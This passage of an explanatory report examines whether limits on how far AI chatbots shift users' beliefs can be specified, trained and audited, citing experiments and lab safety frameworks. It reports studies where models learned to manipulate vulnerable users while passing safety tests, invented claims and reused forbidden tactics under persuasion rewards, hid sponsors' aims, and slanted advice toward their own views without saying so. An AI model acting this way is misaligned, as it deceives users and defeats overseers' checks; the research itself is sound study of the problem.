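The labels and the warning together lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A reader can learn from a "Sponsored" tag who paid, but not that the book is worse than the others. Few people have firm views about a novel they have never heard of, whereas most have at least some opinion to defend on policy questions.

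Any kind of disclosure depends on an honest operator, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that users may get used to it. A dishonest sponsor can show harmless instructions, or none, and tell its model to hide its aim. But when the bookshop chatbot hid its aim, the amount by which sponsored choices exceeded the 20% expected by chance fell by half. Sponsors might therefore persuade fewer people if audits or penalties made them afraid of being noticed, even if nobody read the labels.

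## Can a cap on influence be specified, trained and checked?

Word limits, accuracy rules and warnings restrict how a chatbot goes about persuading people. An influence cap would restrict the result. It is a stated maximum for how far a system may move a user's belief, by whatever means. Write p for the probability a user gives a claim before a conversation, q for the probability afterwards, and D(p, q) for some measure of the distance between them. A designer could then set any of these caps:

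- **Average cap:** D(p, q), averaged over all conversations, is at most c.
- **Single-conversation cap:** D(p, q) is at most c in every conversation.
- **Running cap:** D(p₀, q) is at most c after every conversation, where p₀ is the user's belief when the record began.

Babichenko and colleagues call an average cap an ex ante constraint and a single-conversation cap an ex post constraint. With the same measure and the same c, the ex post constraint is always at least as strict as the ex ante one, by a margin that depends on the measure.

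In their example, a user starts at 50% and the sender gains only from beliefs above that, in proportion to how far above they are. Suppose the measure is the user's final belief and the cap is 55%. A cap on the average has no effect, because the sender can reveal the whole truth, which leaves half of the users at 100% and half at 0%, for an average of 50%. A cap on each conversation cuts the sender's gain from 0.5 to about 0.09. The average belief never moves among people who reason by Bayes' rule and understand the sender's strategy, so a cap on the average change in belief can't restrict anyone unless the measure counts movement in both directions.

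### A cap that blocks honesty first

One such measure is the amount of information a message carries, in bits. Babichenko and colleagues suggest capping it to protect privacy in online advertising, where the information is about a web user and the cap is meant to limit how much is revealed. The same cap can do harm in persuasion, where the listener usually wants the information.

The table compares the prosecutor's best plan, in which a flag raises the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to 50%, with an honest investigation that always reveals the truth.

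| | Guilty verdict suggested | Innocence revealed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's plan | 0.13 bits | 0.51 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Honest investigation | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits | 0.88 bits |

An average cap of 0.3 bits would allow the prosecutor's plan but forbid the honest investigation. A cap of 0.3 bits on every message would allow his flags, which are misleading, but not his clearances, which are true. He would have to make the clearances less conclusive, so that the judge still gave those defendants a 5% chance of being guilty. This would only reduce the share of defendants convicted from 60% to 56%.

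A sponsor could also plan to use all the influence a cap allows. Babichenko and colleagues prove that, for questions with few possible answers, a computer can quickly find a strategy close to the best one the constraints allow.

### Three times the odds

A cap on the odds is easier to state. Suppose no conversation may multiply or divide a user's odds on any claim by more than 3. A user who thinks a claim is 50% likely has odds of 1, which could rise to 3, or 75%. A user at 10% could go from odds of 1/9 to 1/3, or 25%, and a user at 1% could only reach about 3%. The cap therefore allows larger changes in probability for undecided users than for those who are nearly sure.

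A cap that lets each conversation at most triple the odds a user gives a claim still allows large shifts over several conversations. A user who starts at 50% can go to 75%, 90%, 96.4%, 98.8% and, in the fifth conversation, 99.6%. A user who starts at 10% can pass 99% in the seventh.

Most persuasive conversations would stay well below the cap. If we treat ratings as probabilities, the average British shift, from 40 to 52.9, multiplies the odds by only 1.68. Ten such conversations would take someone from 40% to over 99% if each had the same effect on the odds and none of the effect faded in between. The cap would have prevented one person's belief in the aircraft-trail conspiracy from rising from 49% to 99% in one sitting, since that shift multiplied the odds by about 100.

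Limiting a chatbot's total influence on a user requires the running cap, which in turn requires a record of what each user believed at the start and believes now. On contested subjects, that record amounts to a file of people's political and moral opinions. A sponsor would need the same information to steer users toward a chosen belief. Someone who uses two accounts, or two companies' chatbots, gets two allowances unless the companies pool their files, which would be worse for privacy.

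A company could do without the record by making the cap for each conversation very small, but a chatbot held to such a cap could hardly answer a question. If a user might have 52 conversations on a subject in a year and the odds may at most triple over all of them, each conversation may multiply the odds by only 1.02, which would move someone's belief from 50% to 50.5%.

The record would also have to be accurate. When Shen and colleagues had language models predict people's ratings from transcripts, the typical error was about 20 points. If a chatbot with that error estimates that a user has moved from 50% to 75%, the true figure could be 55% or 95%. The user's odds would then have risen by a factor of 1.2, which is well inside the cap, or by a factor of 19. Asking the user directly would be more accurate, but few people want their assistant to survey them after every chat.

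### Shift compared with what?

Suppose the woman who rates the cycle lane at 30 rates it at 44 a month later. In that month she talked with a chatbot, but a cyclist was also injured on the high street. Applying a cap requires working out how much of the 14-point rise the chatbot caused, so it needs a baseline, which is the rating she would have given if she hadn't talked with the chatbot.

The problem is older than chatbots. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried two baselines for systems that choose what people see online. The first was the user's initial preferences, which they called very crude because people change their minds for good reasons and a system shouldn't try to prevent that. The second was how the user's preferences would have changed if the system had picked items at random. Ideally, they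 would have compared each user with a version of that user who could see and process everything available, but no such data exist.

The baseline for a chatbot's influence could be no conversation, a conversation about something else, a balanced account or a search engine, and the choice can decide whether a system passes. In the health part of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to choose between two invented food supplements. Some people talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, while others read one-sided cards. Among those who had no preference or already leaned toward the promoted supplement, fewer became surer after talking with the chatbot than after reading the cards. Measured against the cards, the chatbot's influence on this group was negative, though it may still have moved them a good deal compared with reading nothing.

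A more ambitious baseline is what people would conclude after thinking the matter through. Shen and colleagues describe *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt and colleagues, which compares the opinion changes language models cause with those in deliberative polls, where a group of citizens studies and discusses an issue before answering. Opinions moved in the same direction in both cases across political topics. This gives a reason to prefer some shifts over others, but it requires a deliberative poll on every subject, and agreement in direction doesn't show whether the changes were similar in size.

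### A cap that also stops corrections

The odds cap limits accurate corrections as much as false claims. If someone is 90% sure that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, a chatbot under the cap could bring them down only to 75% in one conversation. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, correcting a chatbot's false claims moved people further than the claims themselves had, so any cap tight enough to prevent the deception would also have blocked part of the correction.

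One option is to cap methods instead of shifts, so that a chatbot may change people's beliefs by any amount if it uses fair means. Chatbots could then still correct false beliefs, since no one forbids good evidence as a tactic. Such a cap can also work by alerting users to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the chat. People moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's harmful aim with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it. This is a bigger reduction than most warnings achieve, perhaps because the notice appears next to the sentence it concerns. The two groups did not differ in confidence in their final beliefs.

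Under a limit on methods, a chatbot can still mislead users with an approved method. For example, it could avoid all eight manipulative cues on Akbulut and colleagues' list and still mislead users by selecting which facts to present.

A designer could instead make the cap depend on the truth, with no limit on moving people toward well-established facts and a tight limit on moving them away. This seems right to medical and lay users alike for drug doses. But somebody has to decide what is established, and the question of whether the council *should* build a cycle lane has no factual answer.

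The remaining option is to base the cap on the user's consent. A person who asks a chatbot to argue against her view has agreed to a large shift on that subject, unlike someone who asks for a recipe. Shen and colleagues' account of manipulation also supports using consent, because it depends on whether the AI pursues an undisclosed aim to which the user hasn't agreed. Consent works well as a standard for stealth persuasion and for debates that users start. It is less clear what people agree to when they ask for help with a decision, as many chatbot users do.

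These answers can be combined. The most workable version would probably let users lift a tight default cap on contested questions, but not a ban on deceptive methods.

### Penalties in training

Carroll and colleagues put their baselines into the training objective. Their simulated recommender was rewarded for how much users valued its choices, judged by their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. A system that changed people's tastes to please them more easily scored badly on the last two. Training with these terms cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05.

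Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to want something similar for language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users from hints in their background, encouraged their harmful habits and behaved well with everyone else. Adding ordinary safety training improved the models' scores on safety tests more than it improved their behaviour.

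More recent work has mostly penalised the methods of persuasion rather than the size of the belief change. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger language model played a juror who started at a 10% or 50% probability of conviction and reported a new probability after each of three speeches. Training with a reward based only on the juror's change in belief increased the smaller prosecutor's effect on the juror who started at 10% from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also increased the prosecutor's invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

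The researchers then changed the reward to, in essence,

change in belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used,

with eleven tactics on the list, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority. After training with this penalty, the models used 55% to 57% fewer kinds of forbidden tactic per trial. If they had first studied clean speeches by GPT-5.4-mini, the reduction was 61% to 72%. They still became more persuasive during training, by 26% to 49%, though much less so than without the penalty.

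Under this formula, such a penalty doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. A lie that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.3, so it still increases the net reward. The penalty also counts each tactic only once per trial, so inventing a second fact adds no further penalty. In the results, coercive tactics fell more than distortions of the evidence did.

Two gentler remedies failed. Models given a list of forbidden tactics in their instructions soon went back to using them once training rewarded persuasion, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the tactics were forbidden. Other models learned to identify invented claims almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. The ability to identify false claims evidently isn't enough to stop a model from making them when training rewards them.

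These trials involved no people, and the same model both played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prosecutor learning which tactics this model misses.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, avoided that problem by using one company's model as the judge in training and another's in testing. Their method also doesn't require measuring a user's beliefs, because the baseline is how the same model treats the other side. They give the model matched requests about, say, socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and compare the answers. One score measures whether the tone and framing are balanced across the pair, and another measures whether the answers are helpful.

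Training has to reward both balance and helpfulness, because a model can score well on one while failing the other. A model that hedges about everything is balanced but useless. If it instead enthusiastically adopts the slant of each request, it is helpful but slanted in both directions. The training reward for balance is therefore multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced non-answer gets little or no reward.

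| Model | Balance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the commercial models tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Training on about 500 requests of each type was enough to make a small model more balanced than much larger ones. But balance only limits favouritism, so a perfectly balanced chatbot could still move every user a long way toward whichever side they asked about. Balance is also the wrong aim when one side is false.

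None of these projects trained a model to keep a person's change in belief under a stated number. A reward can stop rising once the change reaches that cap, but training would also need a simulated user whose beliefs change as a real person's do, which is still missing.

### Testing on people and on simulated people

Testers can check a cap on average influence, but only with a large experiment. In Shen and colleagues' data, individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. To measure one model's average effect on one topic to within 1 point, a tester would need about 3,700 people in the chatbot group and as many in the control group.

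The result might not hold elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues ran the same tests in Britain, the United States and India, and the Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Effects also differed between public policy, finance and health.

A single-conversation cap is harder still, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought without the chat. Averages also hide the users who most need protection. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 50 points and didn't affect the rest, the average shift would be 1 point. A test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including none of the affected users. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals, and sometimes better, on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

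Simulated users cost almost nothing, so a tester could run millions of conversations and include as many vulnerable users as needed. But simulated users don't behave enough like people. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones, and Moore and colleagues found that an ordinary language model playing a listener could be swayed by repetition alone. Testers can use simulations to find conversations that deserve a closer look, but not to certify that a system stays under a cap of a given number of points.

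### Advice that leans toward the model's own view

Auditors can also examine what the chatbot writes without studying its users. Usually, they have a model argue each side of an issue and check whether it does so equally well. A study from November 2026 found that models can pass this test and still give slanted advice.

In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues asked six models 220 questions without a correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to discuss the question as a hypothetical, or to advise a user who faced the decision and leaned one way. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had chosen.

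Each question yields one score when the user leans toward the model's side (s₁) and another when the user leans away from it (s₂). From these they calculated

own influence = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and ask influence = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

If a model follows the user, the scores are +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the ask influence is 4. If it pushes its own side regardless of the user, both scores are +4, so its own influence is 4 and the ask influence is 0.

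When asked to argue a side, all six models followed the request almost completely, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no sign of their own choice. Their own choices showed more in hypotheticals and advice, especially on moral questions. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies.

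In hypotheticals, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned having one in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok 4.6 in 1%.

Pradhan and colleagues examined the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. From Ministral's activity, a simple classifier could identify which side the model had chosen on policy questions with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though its replies followed the user almost perfectly. Pushing the activity the other way changed the advice. In hypotheticals, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, whereas a random push of the same strength had little effect. The researchers suggest such a push as a possible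 way to remove a model's opinion from its advice. However, when they applied it only where the model disagreed with the user, the replies moved toward agreeing with the user, which is another kind of steering.

A rule could cap the score used in the study, for example by requiring a model's own influence on policy questions to stay below 0.5. Anyone with access to the model could check this without a record of any user's beliefs. But the score only describes the model's text. Pradhan and colleagues didn't measure whether the tilted advice changed anyone's mind, and measures of manipulative language have so far predicted that poorly. A model can also meet the rule by never reaching a verdict, which is why Phan and colleagues score helpfulness as well.

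### What binds developers now

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on changes in belief. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Neither would easily cover a chatbot that quietly shifted a million people's views on cycle lanes by 5 points, because no single user would have suffered much.

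AI companies' safety frameworks list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to test for before release. The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded the risk from low to critical. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and leaves out persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures restrict what customers may do with a model but don't limit how far it may change their beliefs. The company was still applying the framework in August 2026, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows.

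The change had critics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a category for research, and added that similar frameworks at other labs lacked it too. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz's remark about other labs is the best available evidence on Anthropic, but it is weak because it doesn't name the company and dates from the spring of 2025. If Anthropic's framework still omits persuasion, it sets no numerical limit on it either.

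Google DeepMind went the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the abilities its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers (Google DeepMind, 2025). The contents of version 3.1 still list it. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, dates that version to April 2026 and criticises it for relying on the company's internal judgement. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) had described the manipulation threshold as exploratory. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial, or what baseline to measure it against.
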